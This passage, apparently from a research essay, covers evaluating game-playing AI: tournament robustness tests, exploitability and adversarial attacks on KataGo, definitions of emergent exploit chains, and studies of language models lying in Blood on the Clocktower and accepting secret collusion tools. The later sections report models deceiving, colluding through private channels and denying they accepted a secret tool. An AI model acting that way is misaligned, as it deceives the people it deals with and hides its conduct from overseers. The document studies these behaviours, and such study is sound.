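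Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin with Bradley–Terry ratings instead. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose a schedule with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength. Each new model needs about log₂ M opponents on a leaderboard of M models, or five on a leaderboard of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round robin. These results are based on a judge's preferences, but using a single baseline causes the same problem in games.

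### Testing the pool

The easiest test is to leave out each opponent in turn and recompute the ranking, which requires no new games. The organiser can then publish the best and worst rank that each policy reaches. In Axelrod's first tournament, this test would have shown that tit for tat's lead depended on Graaskamp and Downing.

Leaving out one opponent at a time would not have exposed the Southampton team, because each winner had many helpers and could spare any one. Organisers should therefore also leave out whole families, such as all entries from one team, all versions of one base model or all policies saved from one training run. They should define the families before looking at the results, since it's easy afterwards to find a grouping that favours a particular entrant. For Exploding Kittens, leaving out the nine B-grpo policies would show how A-plus ranks without them.

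A further test changes how much each opponent counts. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the average scores of policies A and B against opponent j, and wⱼ the weight of that opponent. A leads B when

Σ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) > 0

If policy A scores higher than policy B against every opponent, no weighting of the opponents can reverse their order. Otherwise, some weightings will, and it is useful to know how extreme they must be. Tit for tat finished 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. It scored 287 points more than that program against Graaskamp and 226 fewer against the other opponents combined, so the order reverses if Graaskamp counts for less than 226/287, or 79%, of an ordinary opponent. Giving every family the same total weight is a sensible starting point, because the number of entries in a family then doesn't affect how much the family counts.

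The differences aⱼ − bⱼ also show how uncertain a lead is if the opponents are treated as a sample from a larger population. With m opponents and a standard deviation s among the differences, the standard error of the average lead is s/√m. In this example the average lead is 4 points per match, s is 88 and m is 15, so the standard error is 23 points. Playing a million more matches against the same 15 programs would not reduce this error much. To reduce it, the organiser needs to add opponents that differ from the existing ones.

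Held-out opponents test whether a ranking extends beyond the original pool. The organiser sets them aside before anyone trains or tunes a policy, and keeps them out of the training data. They should include players at least as strong as the entrants, or the test may only measure who is best at beating weak players, as may have happened in the Exploding Kittens test. Held-out opponents become less useful once their identity and results are public, because the next round of entrants can prepare for them, much as the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament prepared for tit for tat.

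If two policies keep their order through all of these tests, an organiser can reasonably rank one above the other for opponents like those tested. If the order changes, naming the opponents that change it is more informative than publishing an average. A result such as "better against rule-based bots, worse against trained networks" is useful to anyone who knows which kind they will face.

### What no finite pool can show

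No finite pool can show that a policy will do well against every opponent. For example, a program could play tit for tat unless its opponent opens with a particular sequence of ten moves, and then cooperate for the rest of the match. Its results would be identical to tit for tat's in any pool where no opponent plays that sequence. An opponent that moves at random would produce the sequence only once in 1,024 matches on average, but one that knows the sequence could play it and then defect for 5 points a round. The Southampton helpers had a weakness of this kind by design.

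Random sampling supports a more limited claim. If a policy beats all of m opponents drawn at random from a population, we can be 95% confident that less than 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of that population can beat it. The Exploding Kittens champion beat 19 opponents in the playoff, which would give a limit of about 15%. But those 19 were not a random sample, since eight came from the champion's own training run. Even with a random sample, the limit would not cover opponents from outside the population, such as one built specifically to beat the champion.

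## Exploitability: how a policy fares against an opponent trained to beat it

A tournament shows how a policy does against the opponents that entered. Exploitability measures how it would do against the worst opponent possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the value of the game (the player's average score at equilibrium) minus what the policy earns against its best response:

exploitability of π = value of the game − score of π against its best response

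This is also what a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Always throwing rock against it averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 points a game, always throwing paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and always throwing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The best response is to throw paper every time, and because the game's value is zero, the policy's exploitability is 0.1. By the same calculation, R226BOT's is 0.4 and ROCKBOT's is 1, the maximum.

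The uniform player, who mixes evenly, has zero exploitability but averages zero against every opponent. The scores in a round robin of a zero-sum game add up to zero, so unless every player scores zero, at least one finishes above the uniform player. The uniform player therefore never wins a tournament outright, and in a field of weak players it will usually finish behind whoever exploits them best.

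The same thing happens in poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) played two policies against each other in Leduc poker, which has only six cards. One policy came from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium, and had an exploitability of about 0.00001. The other came from ordinary reinforcement learning and was about as exploitable as a player that moves at random. The CFR+ policy won 0.72 a game, only 30% of what a best response to the reinforcement learning policy would have won.

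### Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

Computing a best response exactly means going through every situation in the game. This takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker and is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is hopeless in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an opponent to approximate the best response:

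1. Freeze the policy under test, often called the victim. For the other player, the game is now a single-player problem, because the victim no longer changes.
2. Let the exploiter choose its moves by searching ahead, guided by a neural network. The search predicts the victim's replies by consulting the victim's own policy. In card games, it also uses that policy to work out which hidden cards the victim is likely to hold.
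3. Train the network on the results of the searches and the games, and repeat.
4. Measure the exploiter's average score against the victim.

No exploiter can score more than the true best response, so its score, less the value of the game, is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A high bound proves that the victim has a weakness. A low one may mean that the victim is hard to exploit or that the exploiter is bad at its job. (The final score should come from fresh games. An evaluator who saves many versions of the exploiter and reports the best result will partly be reporting luck.)

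Timbers and colleagues compared their method with local best response, an older technique for poker that looks a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every bet. They tested both methods in a simplified form of no-limit Hold'em, against three very simple victims whose exact exploitability they could calculate. The table gives each victim's exact exploitability in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game, summed over both seats, and the share of it that each method found.

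| Victim | Exact figure | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response does well against the player that always calls because its assumption holds exactly for that player. Exploiting the random player fully takes more planning, and local best response misses a third of the possible winnings. Since each method gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, an evaluator can run several and keep the highest bound.

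An exploiter can also fail completely against a victim that is far from perfect. Timbers and colleagues trained a copy of the chess program AlphaZero and attacked saved versions of it. Their exploiter learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not versions from 100,000 steps or later. They think the exploiter lost every early game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so better players clearly existed.

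The result also depends on the attacker's access to the victim. An attacker that can query the victim's network before each move can predict its replies, whereas one that only sees finished games has to guess them. The large-game experiments used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day, and more compute might have exposed more weaknesses. Some methods avoid training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a given policy goes wrong. This is faster, but an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds.

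In chess and Go, the size of the exploit is a poor guide to a program's strength. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, either some sequence of moves beats it or none does. A strong program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes.

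DeepMind had already used exploiters to train AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft II system. The main agents in its training league had to become strong all-round players, while the exploiters only had to find weaknesses. "Main exploiters" trained to beat the current main agents, and "league exploiters" trained to beat the league as a whole. Saved copies of both joined the pool of opponents that the main agents trained against. This helps to remove the weaknesses that the exploiters find, but measuring those that remain requires a new exploiter, trained after the victim is frozen.

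### The attack on KataGo

The best-known test of this kind is an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The attackers started from random play and learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, the attackers first played early, weaker versions, then versions that searched progressively further ahead.

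The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by exploiting the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, stones that human players would agree are dead still count, and they keep the area around them from counting as the opponent's territory. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing before it had captured them. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit in their own Go program. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

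A repeat of the attack on the patched program, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, exposed a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its search, measured in positions examined per move (visits), helps only a little.

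| KataGo's search | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the 72% win rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, but even the low end is a winning record.

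The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for a cycle like this, because an opponent that had become better at Go would also have beaten KataGo, and they would not have counted that as an attack.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, whereas an amateur-level player should win almost none. People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

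### Defences that new attackers broke

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, this had almost stopped the original attacker. The new network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's website. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened networks, adding about half the computation of its original training. It began winning again, taking 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

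In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds of training in which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

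| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
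| Arms race | Attacker from outside the race | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring attack trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Training the attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the same research group, FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the ring attack fell from the 65% shown in the table to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The outside attacker in the arms race used less than 5% of the defender's compute and rarely won at 4,096 visits. Any statement about whether a defence works should therefore include the number of visits.

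The arms race also shows that testing against a fixed pool of opponents can be misleading. With at least 16 visits, the final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds nearly all the time. A tournament against those eight attackers would have rated it as highly robust, yet the next attacker won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any particular attack takes little computation, but that the defences they tried don't generalise. They suggest that training against enough different attacks might still work. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, which in the arms race took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend.

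Later results look more encouraging, but they come from tests against an attacker that didn't adapt. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board. The attacker won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. This is good evidence that the mixed network handles rings better. But the attacker had trained against KataGo, not this network, and KataGo's defence against the same attacker had looked even better before the attacker trained again.

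KataGo itself switched to transformer networks for its training games in August and September 2026. KataGo's website ranks its networks using over two million games between them. Those games can show that the new networks are stronger, but not whether the ring attack still works, because no network in them uses it. Tseng and colleagues' result with a transformer is a reason not to assume that the new architecture has solved the problem.

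### A weakness, or just a better opponent?

An exploiter may beat its victim because it is the better player overall, not because it has found a specific weakness. The cycle in Go rules out the first explanation for KataGo, but in other games the evaluator has to check by playing the exploiter against other opponents.

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested exploitability in the official two-against-two format of competitive Pokémon. They trained agents on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams of Pokémon, used alpha-Rank to rank them on their cross-play results, and then trained exploiters against the top agent in each group. With one exception, these agents ended up losing nearly every game to their exploiters, despite ranking first in cross-play.

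The exception was the agent trained on a single team, which lost notably less often when the exploiter began from random play. When the exploiter began as a network that already imitated human players, this agent also lost nearly every time. The agent was the same in both tests, so it had done better in the first only because the exploiter was too weak. Three human testers, told to look for exploits, also played five games each against the single-team agent. It won all five against an intermediate player, two against an advanced player, and at least one against a former regional champion. But strong players could adapt to it after enough games.

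The results for the agents trained on many teams are harder to interpret because all the exploiters trained and played with one particular team. Specialising in one team is a large advantage: in cross-play with a team that both had practised, the single-team agent beat the 64-team agent 70% of the time. An exploiter may therefore beat the 64-team agent partly because it plays its own team better, rather than because it has found a flaw in that agent's play. Playing the exploiters against the other agents would help to separate these explanations. An exploiter that beats all of them is a strong specialist, while one that beats only the agent it was trained to beat has found something particular to that agent.

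*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar distinction into its scoring. In its tournaments, language-model agents write programs that play Gomoku (five in a row), chess, bridge or Texas Hold'em. After each of the first three rounds, every agent receives all its rivals' code and the game records, and revises its own program. Ordinary opponents have far less access than this, so an agent that can exploit any rival should be able to do so here.

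Two of the scores help distinguish exploitation from general improvement. Counter-adaptation compares how an agent's new and old programs perform against the programs its rivals submitted in the previous round. Global learning compares how its later programs and its first one perform against the programs from every round. If a revision raises an agent's score against last round's rivals from 50% to 70% but lowers its score against the full collection from 50% to 45%, the agent has learned to exploit those rivals but become a worse player overall. If both scores rise, at least part of the gain is general improvement.

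Fu and colleagues ran two tournaments with eleven entries in total. In Hold'em, ten of the eleven improved on their first program by the global measure. In chess, only two improved and eight got worse. The largest drop was 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a simple agent based on GPT-5. Fu and colleagues suggest that Hold'em strategies are simpler and easier to learn from rivals' code. The models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the two measures would work just as well for them.

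### Attacking a written strategy

An exploiter can be a strategy written in plain language rather than a neural network. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods that each produce such strategies for 13 games and negotiations, with a single language model playing all of them. To test robustness, the researchers froze one strategy and had another language model rewrite the opposing strategy ten times, each time after reading the records of four matches. The robustness score is the frozen strategy's lowest score across the ten rounds.

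The paper's own method, MAFP, repeatedly writes a response to a summary of everything the other side has tried so far. The runner-up in the tournament asks a model to reason about what its opponents are thinking. MAFP averaged 0.533 out of 1 in the tournament and the runner-up 0.527, but the gap was wider against opponents trained to beat them, where MAFP scored 0.421 and the runner-up 0.369.

The robustness scores look too low, however, because each is the lowest of ten noisy results, which tends to fall below the true score even if the attacker never improves. Suppose a strategy's true score stays at 0.5, and each round's result is an average over 32 wins and losses (four matches in each of the study's eight repetitions). The lowest of ten rounds would then be about 0.36 on average, which is close to what most of the methods scored. This noise affects all nine methods, so it doesn't explain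 MAFP's lead, but it makes it hard to tell how much damage the attacker did. Replaying the most successful attack in fresh matches would give a fairer figure. Most of the lowest scores came in rounds two to four, so extra matches might help more than extra rounds of rewriting.

### Several players and mixed motives

In games that are not zero-sum, researchers usually measure how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the others' policies stay fixed. *ApproxED* (2023) defines exploitability this way and applies it to games including a three-player version of matching pennies. Shen and colleagues call the same quantity the deviation gain. It is zero by definition at a Nash equilibrium, but outside zero-sum games it doesn't measure how much a player could lose.

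One reason is that the attacker's gain and the victim's loss are now separate numbers. An example is tit for tat in a 200-round prisoner's dilemma match with Axelrod's payoffs.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Tit for tat's total |
|---|---|---|
| Another tit for tat | 600 | 600 |
| Best response (defects only in the last round) | 602 | 597 |
| Always defects | 204 | 199 |

An opponent that maximizes its own score can gain only 2 points by exploiting tit for tat, which loses 3. An opponent that always defects makes tit for tat lose 401 points, but gives up 396 of its own. Whether tit for tat counts as robust therefore depends on whether the evaluator expects selfish or spiteful opponents.

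Testing for robustness alone can also favour undesirable policies. In Shen and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, one variant of their method settled on constant defection. It had the best robustness score, 0.469, while no other method scored above 0.133. Constant defection is hard to exploit, but two players who always defect earn 1 point each per round, when they could have earned 3.

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy doesn't protect a player even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. The two don't need to communicate during the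 game and could have developed the same habit separately. An evaluator should therefore state how many seats the attacker controls, because a policy that is safe against one exploiter may lose heavily to two.

In a common-payoff game such as Hanabi, the usual procedure of training a player to maximise its own score with a frozen policy produces an ideal teammate for that policy, not an attacker. To find the worst case, the evaluator would have to train a saboteur to minimise the joint score, and almost any cooperative policy would do badly with one. Cross-play with competent but unfamiliar partners is usually a more useful test.

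## What counts as an emergent exploit chain

Exploitability measures how much an opponent can win from a policy, but not how. Some exploits take a single move, such as throwing paper against ROCKBOT. Others, such as the ring attack on KataGo, take a long series of moves that gain little until the last one. Such a series is usually called an exploit chain, a term from computer security that has no settled definition for games.

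Security definitions of a chain require its steps to depend on one another. MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a chain as a sequence of two or more weaknesses in which one can directly create the conditions for the next. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) instead defines a chain by the attacker's actions, as two or more interdependent exploits in sequence.

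Some links in an exploit chain are not weaknesses. In *ChainAgent*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 7,251 published exploits for web software and kept 386 as chains, because in those an earlier step made a later one possible. In 49 of the 386, one link was a feature that worked as its designers intended. For example, one attacker uses a database flaw to write a command into a phone system's list of scheduled tasks. The flaw cannot run the command, but the system's scheduler runs whatever is on the list. A definition for games also needs to include links that are not weaknesses, since most steps in a game are ordinary legal moves.

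### Four conditions

A workable definition for games has four conditions. A series of actions by one player, or by several players for their joint benefit, is an exploit chain if:

1. It has at least two steps in a particular order.
2. Each step is needed for a later one, or for the final gain. Without it, the rest would be impossible or would no longer pay.
3. It ends in a gain, meaning a higher score on average than the player would otherwise have had.
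4. The gain depends on a specific weakness in an opponent or in the rules as implemented. If someone repaired that weakness and changed nothing else, the gain would disappear.

As a separate condition, a chain is emergent if it arose in training or play and nobody programmed, demonstrated or requested it. The Southampton programs that fed points to one another in the prisoner's dilemma exploited a tournament format that let one team enter many programs. They formed an exploit chain, but it was not emergent because the team wrote every step in advance.

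Several things resemble exploit chains but fail one of the conditions.

| Resembles a chain | Example | Why it isn't one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound long-term strategy | Developing one's chess pieces before attacking | It pays against strong opponents too, so it needs no specific weakness |
| One-step exploit | Throwing paper against ROCKBOT | It has only one step |
| Lucky sequence | Three reckless bids in a row that all turn out right | It doesn't pay on average |
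| Rule loophole | Software that replaces an invalid move with "cooperate" | It is a weakness, not a series of actions |

A loophole can still be the weakness a chain exploits. A lucky sequence is the hardest of these to recognise from a single game, because its record looks the same as a real chain's. Replay tests can distinguish the two, since a lucky sequence doesn't succeed reliably when repeated.

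### A combination, a betrayal and a bluff

An exploit chain is an ordered series of steps, each dependent on the one before, that wins by using a weakness the opponent could correct. For example, if a chess program always captures an undefended queen, a player who knows this can offer the queen in a position where taking it loses. Correcting that one habit would defeat the trap. A player might also give up a queen to force the enemy king into the open and deliver checkmate three moves later. Those steps are ordered and dependent too, but if the checkmate is truly forced, they are not an exploit chain, because they work against every reply and leave the opponent no weakness to correct. The opponent's mistake was allowing the position in the first place.

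A betrayal after a sincere alliance is a less clear case. Suppose A and B, two players of Diplomacy, agree to leave their shared border undefended, and A means to keep the agreement. Ten turns later the situation has changed, and A attacks across the border. The alliance made the attack possible and A gained from it, so the first three conditions hold. The fourth usually fails, because anyone who wants allies has to risk betrayal, and taking a reasonable risk is not a weakness. But if B never moves troops back once a treaty is in place, even when A's armies are gathering, B has a specific flaw. The same moves by A then form an exploit chain, even though A was sincere at the start.

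A bluff that works on everyone might seem to exploit nobody in particular. Consider a poker player with a hopeless hand who bets as much as is already in the pot. The bluff wins one pot if the opponent folds and loses one if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, it earns

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

pots on average. An opponent who folds half of the time leaves nothing to gain. If every opponent in the pool folds 70% of the time, the bluff earns 0.4 pots against each of them, because they all share a weakness. This could easily happen in a pool of similar language models. A weakness is specific if it is one particular habit that could be corrected, however many players have it. The bluff on its own is still a one-step exploit. It becomes part of a chain if the player first shows several strong hands on purpose, so that opponents fold more often later.

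### Hide-and-seek

The best-known emergent exploit chain in a game comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which two teams of one to three players each learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each moment the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

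Players lost points for going too far outside the play area, but nothing rewarded them for using objects. They started without any strategy and learned only by playing against one another, and six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
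| Using a ramp to get over the fort's walls | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building the fort | Hiders | Later still |

To box surf, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box, rides it across the arena to the fort and jumps in. This works because the simulation lets players move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not standing on the ground. If a player is holding the box it stands on, the box moves too.

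Box surfing meets all four conditions. Each step makes the next one possible, and the ride would be impossible if players could push themselves only while on the ground. Using a ramp also takes several steps, but it is a less obvious case because it stops working once the hiders lock the ramps away. It is an exploit chain against hiders who leave the ramps within reach, and it exploits a weakness in their play rather than in the physics. Anyone who reports a chain should say which opponent or rule it exploits, because a small change in either can end it.

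Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI, where most of them worked, wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the forts but not the surfing. The forts and the surfing are both emergent because nobody programmed, demonstrated or requested them. A behaviour can therefore be emergent even if researchers predicted it, although surprise is evidence that nobody requested it.

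The players also found other flaws. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and that hiders used faulty contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. In a variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders pushed the still-frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as Baker and colleagues had hoped. The loophole was a rule that let players push frozen opponents, and the chain was to push the seekers and then wall them in.

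Baker and colleagues report that agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours on a large computing system, to reach ramp defence. When they cut the batch size (the amount of experience behind each update) from 64,000 to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached it. All six stages appeared with randomly placed walls, at most four without walls, and only two when the team sizes, boxes and starting positions were also fixed. A small or uniform training run that produces no exploit chains is therefore weak evidence that the game has none.

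### Deception in Blood on the Clocktower

Language models can describe their plans in words, which provides evidence that was not available for the hide-and-seek networks. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game like Mafia. A good team tries to find and execute the Demon, who leads an evil team and kills a player each night. Only the evil players know who is on which side. Patel ran 386 games for about $20,000, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92% of games between them.

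In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. The Baron, a teammate who did not need to stay alive to be useful, then suggested a sacrifice. The table separates the recorded acts from Patel's account of what they meant.

| What the players did | Patel's reading |
|---|---|
| The Baron told the Demon in private, "I'm expendable", and suggested that the Demon accuse him | The Baron sacrificed himself for the team |
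| The good players executed the Baron, and a player who could check his role announced that the accusation had been right | The Demon became the most trusted player |
| The Demon survived and the evil team won | Trust protected the Demon until the end |

The first reading is well supported, because the Baron explained the purpose of the sacrifice beforehand. He even mentioned that a good player might confirm his role, which would make the Demon more credible. The last reading is plausible but harder to establish from one game, since the good team might have missed the Demon anyway. If Patel is right, the sequence meets all four conditions. The good players' weakness was taking one correct accusation as proof of honesty.

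In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes the evil team win immediately. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died. She noted in her private reasoning that the town would have no way of knowing that this had happened. She publicly supported the execution and argued that if the game continued afterwards, the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next. The Saint agreed, and the Demon used his last words to reinforce the agreement. Every step depended on the good team's assumption that killing the Demon would end the game.

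Patel chose these two games from hundreds because they were impressive, so they show that current models can devise such schemes, but not how often models do so or how often the schemes work. Each evil team also consisted of copies of one model, which may make coordination easier. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are about equally good at playing evil. OpenAI's lead comes from the good role, in which its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The good teams in both games were Anthropic models, so the same schemes might fail against more suspicious opponents.

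### An offer to collude

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept a secret advantage over other players. One of their two games was Liar's Bar, in which four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination.

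Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player a secret tool. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave both partners strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. They made each offer 100 or 500 times to each of twelve models, and ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

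Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused when the offer called the tool unfair. When the offer no longer called it unfair but still described it as private and exclusive, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

The other ten models also accepted fair tools, which were open to every player, at least 95% of the time, so some of them may have been accepting whatever was offered rather than choosing to cheat. The larger models among them were more selective and turned down most offers that raised ethical concerns.

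Four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) then played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, paired players challenged 30.7% of the time after they received the message channel, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. Zeng and Rudzicz also classified 1,869 private messages from 31 games. Players revealed their cards in 79.6% of the messages, chose targets in 73.6% and agreed not to challenge each other in 73.7%.

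Cooperation between partners was not emergent when it followed the hints, which told them not to challenge each other and to challenge everyone else. Players who used the secret channel chose their own tactics and made the same pact in their own words. Their sequence of pact, bluff and withheld challenge meets the four conditions when the partner is next in turn, because only the next player may challenge the bluff. But it is only partly emergent, because the experimenters created the channel and advertised it as an advantage over the other players.

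### Two copies at Liar's Poker

Players can also seem to collude without exchanging messages. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a network called Solly to play Liar's Poker. In their small version, three players each hold three digits from 1 to 3. Players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s", and each must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise once more. The final bidder gains one point from each opponent if the bid was right and loses one to each if it was wrong.

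Dewey and colleagues had Solly play against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. Per 100 rounds, the copy that bid just before Solly won 15 points, the other copy lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suggest "likely a subtle form of collusion" between the copies. Both bid according to their own cards, hardly considered bluffing and treated other players' bids as honest too. One copy's bid therefore revealed much of its hand to the copy that bid next.

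The scores don't look much like successful collusion. The two copies together gained only 3 points per 100 rounds, and one copy's loss nearly matched the other's gain. Solly's 3-point loss may also be due to chance. If scores varied as much from round to round as in Solly's three-player games against people, the standard error would be nearly 5 points per 100 rounds even after 1,000 rounds.

The o3 pair therefore does not meet the definition. The copies made no clear joint gain, and the winning copy made one well-informed bid at a time, which is a one-step exploit of a predictable neighbour. Dewey and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found no sign that it was adapting to the other players or looking for exploitable habits. The copies shared a convention, much like the private codes that self-play produces in Hanabi. The assumption that bids are honest happened to be right about a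 copy but wrong about Solly, which had learned to bluff. Replacing one o3 with a different model would help test this explanation.

A shared convention can still harm other players. If two copies of a model could interpret each other's bids and a third player could not, the copies might win more from that player than two unrelated models would. Their joint gain could then meet the third condition even if neither copy planned it.

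### Does intent matter?

The four conditions leave out intent, although security researchers often include it in their definitions. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains*, for instance, describes a sequence "intended to compromise a target host". Requiring intent makes sense when the attackers are people, but it is awkward for trained networks, because nobody can ask a hide-and-seek network why it dragged a box to a ramp. A player with an exploitable habit also loses just as much to an opponent who found the exploit by accident as to one who planned it.

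Intent still matters for predicting what a policy will do next. If an evaluator blocks one step of a chain, a policy that plans should look for another route to the same gain, while one that only repeats a learned routine should fail. In the Clocktower game, the evaluator could remove the good player who confirmed the Baron's role and see whether the evil team found another way to make the Demon look honest. This test relies on behaviour, so it works for both networks and language models.

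What models write is weaker evidence, though a message that sets out a plan before the first step, like the Baron's, is more convincing than an explanation afterwards. Zeng and Rudzicz report that some recent models denied having accepted a secret tool when only their public report was visible. Even a model's private reasoning may leave out some of what led to its decision.

### When the prompt asks for it

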